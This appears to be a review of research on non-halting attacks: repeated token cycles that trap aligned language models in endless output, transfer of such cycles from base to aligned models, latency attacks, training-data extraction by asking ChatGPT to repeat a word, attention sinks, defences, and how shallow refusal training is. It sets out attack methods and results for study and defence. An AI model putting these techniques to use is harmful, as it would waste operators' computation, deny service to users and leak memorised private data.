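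Vera Zúñiga's work on prompts comes closest to testing the conjecture. It compared one model before and after instruction tuning, which raised the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, by 60.5 points. Yet the model stayed in the same broad category, based on how many runs ended at a self-repeating token and how concentrated the end points were. This fits the idea that fine-tuning leaves loops in place, but the comparison covers only one pair of models with a two-token window, and the category does not show whether the same tokens still repeated.

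Adding text before the input had a much larger effect. In one model, about 95% of runs ended at a self-repeating token when no text was added. Adding nine tokens of chat template cut this to zero, while adding nine tokens of ordinary prose raised it to 100%. A chat template could therefore keep an aligned model out of a loop that its weights still allow.

With a sliding window, that protection would not last once a loop had started, because the template would eventually leave the window. In a system that stops when the window is full, the template would stay in the window throughout. For a base model's cycle to trap an aligned model permanently, the aligned model's weights must preserve the loop, and some request must lead the model into it despite the template. The theorem guarantees neither condition, so both need to be tested experimentally.

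## The experiment: a cycle found on a base model, tried on aligned models

Hammouri and colleagues used a two-stage attack to test whether a cycle found on a base model can trap an aligned model. In the first stage, the attacker joins a few unrelated tokens into a sequence, repeats it and gives the result to a base model. The sequence is a valid cycle if the model keeps repeating it endlessly; otherwise, the attacker tries another. In the second stage, the attacker sends an aligned model copies of the valid cycle, presented as a passage of text, with a request that leads the model to build its answer from that passage.

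The message only gets the model to write the first few copies of the cycle itself. It does not ask for endless repetition, which aligned models have mostly learned to resist. If the conjecture about fine-tuning is right, the model continues after those copies as the base model would.

### Llama 3 8B before and after alignment

On the base version of Llama 3 8B, "almost any repetition" led to an endless loop. Two copies of a three-token cycle (six tokens of input) worked, as did three copies of a common first name, each name being a single token. From the start, the output contained only the repeated cycle.

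Meta's aligned version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, looped too, but it needed many more copies than the base model. The three-token cycle needed 17 copies. Two first names needed 38 and 45, and one of those names in capitals, which the tokenizer splits into two tokens, needed 14.

This is the paper's only direct comparison of a base model with its own aligned version. The rise from 3 copies to about 40 doesn't isolate the resistance that training added, because the input also changed. The base model received only the copies, while the aligned model received them inside a request and a chat template. Hammouri and colleagues don't report testing the aligned model on the copies alone, which would have separated the effect of training from that of the surrounding text.

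In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran a similar test on eleven instruction-tuned models. They fed each model up to 200 copies of a piece of text, usually an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia, with no request around it. They call a repetition locked when the sampler has only one candidate left for every token in it. With top-p at 0.9, all the pieces of text they sampled for Llama 3.1 8B, the next release in the series, had locked by the end. So an aligned Llama still loops readily when nothing surrounds the repetition. The request and the template may therefore explain part of the increase in copies, though Chen and Wang tested no base models and used up to 200 copies, far more than 45.

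### One hundred words on five aligned models

The largest experiment tested 100 words, which Hammouri and colleagues describe as randomly chosen, on five aligned models at temperature zero. The request stayed the same, and only the word and the number of copies changed.

| Model | Words that caused a loop | Mean copies needed | Median copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | about 6 | 5 |
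| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 97% | about 5 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B (aligned version) | 91% | about 31 | about 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | about 94 | about 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | about 685 | 701 |

The averages include only the words that worked. On Claude, eight words needed more than 200 copies each, which raised the mean to twice the median. Every count for Gemini ends in 01, from 101 to 1,001, so the researchers seem to have added copies 100 at a time. Somewhat fewer copies might have been enough.

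Nearly all the words are five-letter English words. The percentages may not hold for rarer tokens or longer cycles. Hammouri and colleagues trapped models with cycles of more than 20 tokens. These cycles needed only a few copies but were harder to find.

The attack is also fragile. Adding a space or a line break, or changing a word or two of the request, could stop it from working or change the number of copies it needed. Hammouri and colleagues did not tune the request for each model, so the figures for Claude and Gemini probably underestimate what a determined attacker could have achieved. The figures also don't reliably show which model is safer, since a different wording might have changed the ranking.

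For GPT-4o, "non-halting" means only that the model was still repeating at OpenAI's limit of 4,096 tokens, about 3% of the length the theorem requires. The token probabilities OpenAI returned with each answer suggest that the model was unlikely to exit the loop soon after that limit, though nobody has shown that the loop was permanent. In a two-token loop, the second token was almost certain to follow the first from the beginning, and the first soon became almost certain to follow the second. In a one-word loop, the word's probability dipped occasionally, but the dips became smaller and further apart.

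### Higher temperatures

Most of the models still looped at temperatures above zero, usually with more copies of the cycle. GPT-4o looped at temperatures up to 0.5 with the three-token cycle. The number of copies needed to start a loop is an imperfect measure of a cycle's strength. For example, only 4 copies of one first name made Gemma 2 9B loop, but the loop became less likely as the temperature rose and disappeared above 0.2. The same name with a symbol attached needed 55 copies but still worked reliably at 0.6.

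Hammouri and colleagues expected a loop at temperature 1 to break eventually. In one experiment, only about 4 in 10 runs entered a loop, but those loops did not stop, even when the output ran past 250,000 tokens, about 30 times the model's context window of 8,096 tokens. If the chance of leaving the loop had been 12 in a million at each token, a loop would have lasted that long only 5% of the time.

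The sampler's other settings matter a great deal. When Chen and Wang let the sampler draw from the whole vocabulary, no repetition locked on any of their eleven models. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of repetitions locked, depending on the model. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 first, the same top-p excludes every alternative to a token whose original probability was about 0.82 or higher. A loop of 250,000 tokens at temperature 1 is much less surprising if top-p had removed the tokens that could have ended it.

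A loop can also last a long time without being locked. Chen and Wang gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as writing tables, lists and records in a fixed format, and generated 360 answers at a temperature of 0.6 with no top-p limit. Forty answers looped until they reached the 3,000-token cap. At temperature 1, no answers looped to the cap.

### Loops in retrieval systems

Hammouri and colleagues first noticed endless output in a retrieval system, which searches a store of documents for passages related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Their system used Llama 3 and searched emails from the energy company Enron. They asked it grammatical but nonsensical questions, and it added the five passages closest in meaning to each one. About 0.1% of the questions caused a loop.

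In every case they observed, the retrieved text already contained repetition, such as the same email header several times. Retrieval tends to return near-duplicates together because passages close to the question are often close to each other. The model looped despite instructions to keep the answer under 100 tokens.

These loops are only partly "naturally occurring", as Hammouri and colleagues describe them. Nobody planted the repetition, but the questions were nonsense, and the system's instructions resembled the request in the attack. In a company's retrieval system, both the questions and the instructions would normally be sensible. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore not an estimate of how often real systems fail, but the loops show that the cycle can come from the documents instead of the attacker.

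### What the base model contributed

The attack finds a cycle that traps a base model, and the paper describes the attack's success on aligned models as transfer. That description is informative only if cycles that trap the base model are more likely to trap an aligned model than cycles that don't, which the experiments don't test.

One reason is that screening on the base model rejects almost no cycles. Suppose that 99 of 100 candidate cycles trap the base model and 97 of the 100 trap the aligned one. Even if the two results were independent, about 96 cycles would work on both. An attacker who tried all 100 candidates directly on the aligned model would do about as well as one who screened them first.

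Hammouri and colleagues also report no controls, which would be cycles that failed on the base model and were then tried on aligned models. They don't report testing any of the 100 words on a base model first. Their largest experiment therefore measures how easily a repeated word traps an aligned model, and gives no evidence on whether a base model helps in choosing the word.

The three-token cycle also appears in the researchers' published example of a loop in the retrieval system, where it came from the email addresses. That system was responding to instructions, so it presumably used the aligned version of Llama 3. If so, the paper's main example may have caused a loop in an aligned model before anyone confirmed that it did so in a base one.

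If some cycles are strong against models in general, words that make one model loop should make another loop more often than chance predicts. The results for individual words allow a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looped on 44 words and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 19, but only 6 words worked on both, slightly fewer than the 8 expected by chance. The number of copies needed doesn't carry over reliably either, since one word needed 95 copies to make Llama 3.1 loop but only 2 for GPT-4o. The failures faintly suggest some carryover between models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each failed to loop on three words, and one of these was the same for both, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

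The request itself may cause much of the endless output. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at least nine of the words caused endless output when they appeared only once, so the message contained no cycle. When the passage is a single word, a model that builds its answer from the passage has nothing else to write. Its first few repeats arguably follow the instructions well, and it fails only when it doesn't stop.

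To see how much the request matters, researchers could combine the repeated word with an ordinary request, such as one for a translation, and combine the attack's request with a passage of varied text. The paper reports neither comparison. It does find that small changes in wording can make the attack fail, which suggests that the repeated word is not enough by itself.

Hammouri and colleagues also found loops on an aligned model without using a base model. They used ARCA, a gradient-based search method, to find three-token inputs that would make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write a chosen token twice. They collected 100 inputs for each of 100 tokens. Of these 10,000 inputs, 1,512 made the model continue without end. Each token had at least one such input, and none had more than 50. Many of the published inputs already contain the chosen word, sometimes twice, so repetition in the prompt probably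 helped here too.

Even random inputs can make a chat model repeat itself until it reaches its output limit. In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B Chat strings of randomly chosen tokens at temperature zero until an answer reached the limit of 2,000 tokens. With strings of eight tokens, this took about 390 attempts on average. The researchers read the answers that had reached the limit and found repeated material in all of them, though often with small variations such as a different name each time. ARCA's strings worked much more often, about 15% of the time, but neither method involves a base model.

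Even so, the loops that these searches found in aligned models may well be inherited from their base models. The Llama 3 results also show that some cycles trap both a base model and its aligned version.

### Older and newer versions

Hammouri and colleagues write that newer model versions are more resistant to non-halting, though still vulnerable. The results of their tests on 14 models are mixed. To compare versions, they used a single first name and the same request each time.

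| Developer | Older model | Newer model | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (June 2023): more copies needed | GPT-4o: fewer copies needed | Older |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet: no loops above temperature 0.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: loops at every temperature tested | Older |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: loops up to temperature 0.2 | Experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro (August 2024): no loops | Newer |

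Only Google's models fit the claim, and even the newer one looped at temperature zero when given more than 500 copies of the three-token cycle. Anthropic's models also differed within a single generation. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, looped at every temperature with no more than 36 copies, while the larger Claude 3 models stopped looping above 0.6.

Meta's models don't show steady improvement either. Llama 3 8B Instruct needed 14 to 45 copies of the few cycles for which the paper gives numbers, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct needed only one or two copies for most of the 100 words. The researchers tested the two models on different cycles and with different software, and the software could matter because the attack depends on spacing. Llama 3.2, which came out after the main experiments, also looped at temperature zero.

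All of these models are now old, and no one appears to have published a retest of the attack on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that waste computation, cites the non-halting work but reports that the field lacks comparisons across generations of models. It adds that most methods need access to a model's internals, which makes it hard to study commercial models, especially for loops.

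Research on accidental loops does not settle whether current models would resist a token cycle in the prompt. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found little looping in several instruction-tuned models and links the improvement to larger models and better training data. But it also reports that severe looping has returned in reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and often go back over earlier ones, which gives loops more chances to start. Even a model that rarely loops by accident could loop when someone puts the repetition in the prompt.

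### Countermeasures

Before publishing, Hammouri and colleagues sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google and Meta replied that they already knew about the problem, and OpenAI did not respond. The researchers had also tried the attack on HuggingChat, a public chat site, where it produced a server error, probably because the interface could not handle a response that did not end. Within a week, before the researchers had contacted the site, HuggingChat was showing a shortened version of the repeated output instead.

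The simplest defence is an output limit, but the operator still pays for every token up to the limit, and an attacker can send the same query repeatedly. A low limit reduces this cost but cuts off legitimate answers. In the real conversations that Yu and colleagues checked, more than 99.7% of answers were shorter than 2,000 tokens, so a limit at that length would have affected few users, though reasoning models need a much higher limit.

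Loop detection can stop an answer earlier. Hammouri and colleagues suggest using either a fixed rule that checks for repeating patterns or a small language model that monitors the output. The rule in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) checks for an exact repeat at the end of the text or several identical lines in a row. In a hand check of 81 outputs, it found about 82% of the loops, and about 12% of the outputs it flagged were not loops. An exact cycle of one word should be among the easiest loops to detect, but an attacker who knows the rule could look for loops that vary slightly.

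Other detectors use the model's internal activity instead of its text. Yu and colleagues built one that was 95.2% accurate on six open models but wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal outputs. If one query in 1,000 caused a loop in ordinary use, the detector would interrupt about 26 normal answers for each loop. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) uses internal signals to predict loops in reasoning models before the text visibly repeats. Early warning helps less against a planted cycle, which often starts with the first token of the answer.

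Once a system has found a loop, it can stop the answer, which saves computation but leaves the user without a reply. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes the repeated stretch from the model's stored record of earlier tokens to rescue the answer, while keeping the beginning of the prompt and a sample of the rest. This cut the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points on the paper's own benchmark. Its tasks tend to cause loops, such as extracting details from long, messy documents, but do not include planted cycles. If a prompt contains dozens of copies of a cycle, keeping the beginning may also keep some of those copies.

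Many systems instead try to prevent loops with a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens the model has already used. Chen and Wang show that a penalty with a fixed maximum cannot break a strong enough loop. One common type subtracts the same amount no matter how often a token has appeared. On ten of the eleven models they tested, it left at least 77% of the repetitions locked.

Penalties that grow with the repetition work better but have drawbacks. One widely used penalty, DRY, grows with the length of the repeated stretch. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a loop that contains these often enough can escape it. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every 6 tokens, 61% of the locked repetitions stayed locked. With a colon after every 8, only 0.2% did. DRY also lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics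 problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for exact repetition, the share of tasks completed fell from above 90% to about 10%.

Chen and Wang's alternative counts how many times the same continuation has occurred. When it was used without DRY's length-based penalty, it restored the lost accuracy in mathematics, and only 1 of 1,800 structured answers looped until it reached the length limit. It still interfered with some legitimate copying, which is hard to avoid because a penalty applies to repetition whether or not the user wants it.

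Sampler settings and output limits don't change the model's tendency to loop, so Hammouri and colleagues also recommend further training on long, repetitive inputs paired with answers that end. They accept that no training set can cover every possible input, and the 1,512 inputs from their direct search look nothing like the attack that such training would target. Removing loops from the base model would be more thorough, but they consider it impractical for now. They tested neither approach, so it is not known whether further training would remove the loops themselves or only stop known requests from triggering them.

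## Other studies of repetition and endless output

Hammouri and colleagues argue that aligned models inherit their loops from pretraining. If so, base models should loop readily, and their aligned versions should loop through the same internal mechanisms. Other research gives good evidence for the first prediction. Evidence for the second is mostly indirect, because the main studies don't compare a base model with its own aligned version.

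### Loops without any alignment

In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave base models from the Pythia family the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 ordinary sentences. The models continued each opening for up to 300 tokens using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. In 82% of cases, the continuation fell into a repeating sequence. Pythia models are small and old, and greedy decoding encourages loops, so this rate is weak evidence about current models in normal use. But these models had no chat or refusal training, so pretraining alone was enough to produce the loops.

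In the same work, Mahaut and Franzon asked whether a loop that arises by itself works like one that the prompt starts. For each natural loop, they built a second prompt containing two copies of the repeated sequence, which led the model to produce the same output. The model was confident about the repeated tokens from the beginning with the original prompt, but with the copied prompt it started out much less certain and became sharply more confident over the first few repetitions.

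The two kinds of loop also relied on partly different attention heads, the components through which a model draws on earlier tokens. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how strongly each head favoured the next token of the cycle over the likeliest alternative. In natural loops, most heads favoured the cycle a little. In copied loops, a few heads accounted for most of the push towards the cycle, while others pushed against it, more strongly with each repetition. Two heads favoured the cycle in both kinds of loop, but in natural loops they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies of the sequence. A natural loop may therefore switch on the copying mechanism that a copied loop uses from the start.

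A token-cycle attack resembles the copied condition, so findings about accidental loops may not apply to it. Mahaut and Franzon tested only base models, so their results can't show whether alignment changes either mechanism.

### When ChatGPT stopped repeating

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known case of an aligned model apparently reverting to base-model behaviour. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they tried to recover text that models had memorised in training. They first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to write random snippets and continue them. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, only 0.02% belonged to 50-token passages copied from a 9-terabyte collection of web text. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without conversational training, so alignment seemed to have stopped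 the model from leaking its training text.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It typically wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some copied training data verbatim. For $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the attack, reports that the attack made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

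To find out where the memorised text came from, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages and gave ChatGPT and the Instruct model all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and the Instruct model completed 75%. The two models were probably fine-tuned on different data, so the text both had memorised most likely came from pretraining, and chat training had made it hard to extract without erasing it.

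The attack on ChatGPT is good evidence that an aligned model keeps things from pretraining that ordinary use doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that loops are among them. The Instruct model is also aligned, and OpenAI had not released the base model, so the researchers couldn't test the same request on it. The attack also depended on ChatGPT leaving a loop, whereas a non-halting query needs the model to stay in one.

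Only single-token words had this effect. ChatGPT either kept repeating multi-token words or declined the request. The same difference appeared in the Instruct model, whose probabilities the researchers could see. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. A multi-token word is already a short cycle, so this was an early sign that such cycles could keep an aligned model repeating for a long time.

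OpenAI helped to mitigate the vulnerability, according to the paper's acknowledgements, which don't describe the fix. It could have been further training or a block on such requests, and a block would have left the underlying behaviour in place. A later paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that undo alignment and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

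### Attention sinks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that repeating a word makes a model change the subject because the repeated word acts like the special marker that separates documents in pretraining data. A model learns to ignore whatever comes before this marker and start afresh. In LLaMA 7B, a base model, they found that the internal signals for a repeated token grew similar to those for the marker at the start of a text. LLaMA also stopped repeating the word, but it did not emit training data.

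*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure to the attention sink. In a language model, attention scores determine how much information each token draws from earlier ones. The first token usually gets a disproportionately high score, whatever it is. This seems to help the model write fluently by providing a place for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

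To create a sink, the model has to distinguish the first token from the others. In LLaMA 2, the heads in the first attention layer mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive internal representation. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this representation by adding very large values to it, and heads in later layers then attend to the first token.

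A long run of identical tokens defeats this test because attending to many copies of a token gives almost the same result as attending to that token alone. Yona and colleagues prove that if a fixed opening of k tokens is followed by n copies of one token, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the token on its own as n grows, because the opening's share of the attention shrinks. If the layer gave every token equal weight, an opening of 10 tokens would have half the weight after 10 copies but only 1% after 990. The model then treats each repeated token as if it were the first, and its output diverges from the expected text. When the researchers switched off the neurons responsible, the very large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones.

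The theorem covers a single repeated token. In a longer cycle, each token has different neighbours to attend to, which may be why ChatGPT didn't break off when repeating words of several tokens. However, Yona and colleagues also found groups of different tokens that could trigger the sink without exact repetition.

The study found the responsible neurons in two base models and two aligned ones. A sink appeared after 450 repeats in LLaMA 1 7B and 1,000 in LLaMA 2 7B, both base models, and after 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct, both aligned. The same kind of mechanism is therefore present in aligned models, as the inheritance view predicts. But none of the four is the aligned version of another, so the higher numbers for the aligned models could reflect differences in pretraining. The behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA 2, and even in that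 model some words never produced a sink.

The repair holds a sink neuron at its ordinary value for every token except the first. On five standard benchmarks, it changed the scores of three models by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. Mistral, the only aligned model of the three, scored slightly lower on all five. Yona and colleagues give examples of the repair stopping the failure but do not report a success rate. In one example, the repaired LLaMA 1 keeps repeating the word. That is the right result if a user asked for repetition, but the repair would be a poor defence against endless output because it removes one way for a model to leave a loop.

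### Stopping loops by editing neurons

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tried to stop accidental loops rather than cause them. It studied four instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma 4 family, which sometimes loop when asked for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations. Some repeat the same phrase word for word. Others keep numbering the list but give the same answer for entry after entry.

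In the smallest model, E2B, the researchers found one neuron whose output seemed to promote looping. Reversing the sign of that output eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. But on 96 new answers, it only reduced the number of loops from six to four, removing five and introducing three new ones. A version that changed two neurons did better, and the larger models needed different edits.

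| Gemma 4 model | Edit | Loops in 96 new answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 of 3,840 "experts" (separate subnetworks) | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

These results don't suggest that a single circuit causes the loops. For the 26B model, and for E2B when it wrote out its reasoning first, random edits of the same size sometimes worked as well. The ranking of neurons also changed considerably from one looping answer to another, even for the same prompt. All the loops in the new answers came from four prompts that were reworded versions of ones used to develop the edits, so it isn't clear how well the edits would work on other tasks. Even the better E2B edit made the model's lists less complete.

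The same work also tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B on 400 new prompts. One detector found repetition in 181 of the original model's answers. Editing 100 neurons removed it from 111 of these, but 54 of the 111 still ran to the token limit. Training the model to prefer a different token where a loop begins removed the repetition from all 181, but 113 of them still ran to the limit.

The training result bears on Hammouri and colleagues' view that fine-tuning hides loops without removing them. Further training can suppress accidental loops on prompts the model hasn't seen, but it doesn't always. The same method made no net difference to Gemma 4 E4B, for which the researchers had about a tenth as many training examples. They didn't test the retrained Qwen model on planted cycles. If it still looped on them, the training would only have hidden the tendency. The study also tested no base models, so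 it doesn't show when the Gemma and Qwen loops first appeared.

### Transfer between aligned models

Attackers can exploit long outputs even when the outputs are not exact loops. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that make an AI system slow or expensive to run. A conventional denial-of-service attack usually floods a server with requests, whereas these attacks make each request far slower or more expensive than normal, in a language model's case by prolonging the answer. Gu, Gao and colleagues warn that results in this field are often hard to compare. Two such latency attacks suggest opposite answers about transfer.

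*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on 12 open models and two commercial ones, all instruction-tuned. The method adds a suffix of repeated symbols to an ordinary request, then uses a gradient search similar to GCG to change some of them until the model starts writing the symbols itself.

The researchers placed up to 50 copies of a phrase in a user's message and found almost no effect on how predictable the aligned model's output was. When they placed just a few copies in the model's previous reply instead, the output became almost completely predictable. This supports the design of the non-halting attack, in which a request gets the model to write the first copies of the cycle.

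Li and colleagues ran every prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if at least three answers reached the length limit. Attacks that repeated one symbol and were built directly on a model succeeded on 46% to 100% of requests. Random tokens also worked, though usually less well than the chosen symbols. Shorter cycles worked better than longer ones.

One of the paper's side experiments may be better evidence about inheritance than its main results. When the researchers removed the chat template and gave two aligned models ordinary text to continue, with no attack, answers ran to the length limit for 54% of inputs on GLM-4 9B and 26% on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0% and 1% with the template. The limit was lower without the template, at 1,024 tokens, but the answers were also longer on average. The weights had not changed, so part of what these models had learned about stopping must have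 depended on the template. This fits the idea that a tendency from the base model remains after alignment, although a long answer isn't necessarily a loop.

To test transfer, *LoopLLM* built suffixes on one or two Llama models and tried them on other models. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded with suffixes made from a single repeated symbol.

| Target | No attack | Source: Llama 3.1 8B | Sources: two Llama 3 models | Sources: two Llama 2 models |
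|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | 32 | 51 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 33 | 47 | 27 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0 | 16 | 21 | 42 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 5 | 49 | 76 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 22 | 43 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 10 | 37 | 32 |

The attack transfers across model families, which Li and colleagues attribute to a tendency to repeat that language models share. They didn't test the original, pre-search suffix on the target models, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from repetition alone. The search must contribute something, because adding a second Llama 3 source raised the success rate on every target while the repeated symbol stayed the same.

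The Vicuna results suggest that suffixes may transfer better between models built on the same base model. This version of Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and suffixes from the two Llama 2 chat models worked on it twice as often as those from the two Llama 3 models. On Mistral, the Llama 3 suffixes did better. Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were aligned separately, so a shared weakness could come from their base model. It could also come from their tokenizer, which splits the suffix into the same tokens for both. One model isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

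*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where such weaknesses come from. Its attack tries short prompts, measures how long the answers are and uses the results to choose better prompts, so it needs no access to a model's internals. The transfer tests used prompts found on an 8B Llama that had been fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and answers were capped at 4,096 tokens.

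The prompts worked poorly on four other Llama models, whose answers stayed below 800 tokens, and equally poorly on four unrelated models, including Gemini 2.0 and Kimi. But they often produced very long answers from R1 and from Qwen models fine-tuned on the same R1 data, even though Qwen and Llama were pretrained separately. *ThinkTrap* concludes that the weakness probably came from fine-tuning.

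This comparison is clever because it separates shared pretraining from shared fine-tuning data, but other differences between the models confound it. The four other Llamas had 70 to 405 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the source. They did not include the 8B Llama from which DeepSeek made the source, which would have been the best test of what the fine-tuning added. The R1-trained models are also all reasoning models, which tend to write long answers anyway. Showing that the prompts transferred would require comparing them with ordinary prompts on the same targets, and the transfer results don't include that comparison.

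R1's data can't be the only source of the weakness either. The researchers also found prompts that worked when they searched directly on Llama 3.2 3B, which isn't a reasoning model. They failed on older models such as Llama 2, and suggest that these models could not write long enough answers. If so, the attack partly exploits the ability to write long answers, which developers have deliberately improved.

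The long answers also tended to repeat the same ideas in different words, so they were not simple token cycles. The researchers tested a defence that stopped any answer in which the same four-token sequences recurred too often, but it gave little protection. In another test, on a server with four consumer graphics cards, ten attack prompts a minute slowed the service badly even when answers were capped at 256 tokens.

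### Inherited, shared or acquired

The results of LoopLLM and ThinkTrap conflict less than they seem to, because copying a pattern and reasoning at excessive length are different behaviours. Predicting text rewards a model for continuing patterns, so models pretrained separately can all learn to copy. Fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning teaches a particular style of answer, so prompts that exploit that style would plausibly work mainly on models trained on the same material. ThinkTrap is therefore good evidence that some endless output comes from later training, but not that token cycles do.

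However, if different models independently learn a tendency to copy, a cycle's success across model families is weak evidence that aligned models inherit the weakness from their base models. If a cycle found on base Llama also works on Gemini, Gemini cannot have inherited that weakness from Llama's weights. Hammouri and colleagues' results on GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini fit a shared tendency to copy at least as well as they fit the claim that alignment preserves particular loops. Only their comparison of Llama 3 8B with its own aligned version bears directly on that claim.

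The results for single words are harder to reconcile. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct almost always stopped repeating a one-token word after a few hundred repeats, but the one-word loop that Hammouri and colleagues recorded on GPT-4o became more stable as it continued. Llama 3 8B Instruct needed nearly nine times as many repeats as LLaMA 1 before an attention sink appeared, so one possible reason is that newer models can repeat a word for much longer before the mechanism that interrupts the loop takes effect. If so, an improvement that made models better at repeating a word on request could also have made them easier to trap in a loop. But the two GPT models were also given different requests, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine their internals.

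With an open model, researchers could test this more directly by giving the same planted cycles, including some that fail on the base model, to the base model, its official aligned version and a version fine-tuned on reasoning data. They could also run ThinkTrap's prompts on all three to see whether excessive reasoning appears only after the fine-tuning that is supposed to cause it.

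## Comparisons of base and aligned models: what the training leaves in place

A cycle or prompt found on a base model can work on the aligned version only if alignment leaves the exploited behaviour in place. Researchers have measured how much of the base model's behaviour remains by comparing the two models' token choices, refusals and internal activity. Most of it remains, but refusal, which matters most for jailbreaks, changes more than the rest.

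### Where the two models choose different tokens

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) measured how often alignment changes a model's choice of token. The aligned model answered a question, always picking its most probable token. For each token in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, then checked how highly it ranked that token. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

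Over 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three. In separate figures for three pairs of 7B models, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. The shifted tokens were mainly words of style, such as "However" and "Here", or of caution and refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average in the base model's top five.

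These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use. In a 300-token answer, 5% is 15 tokens, and one of those may decide whether the model refuses. The base model also saw the aligned model's text at every step, so the figures show that it can continue such an answer, but not that it would have started one. If agreement at each position were independent, a base model choosing its own top token would match the aligned model's first ten tokens only 8% of the time.

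A base model can behave much like an assistant if the prompt shows it how. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation, base models given a system prompt and three worked examples matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the same pattern in harmful answers. They paired 330 harmful instructions with answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared what the base and aligned models predicted at each token of those answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

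KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to token v, and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the aligned model gives them 96% and 4% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 2. If the aligned model gives them 50% each and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, it is only 0.005.

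For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the aligned model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later in it. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The aligned model has learned to open with a refusal, but its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer are still close to the base model's.

The openings of refusals are highly formulaic. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A base model also becomes much safer when its answer starts this way. Without a supplied opening, the Llama and Gemma base models produced harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions. When the researchers started the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, a phrase like that is rarely followed by the thing requested,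 so pretraining is enough to teach a model how to finish a refusal.

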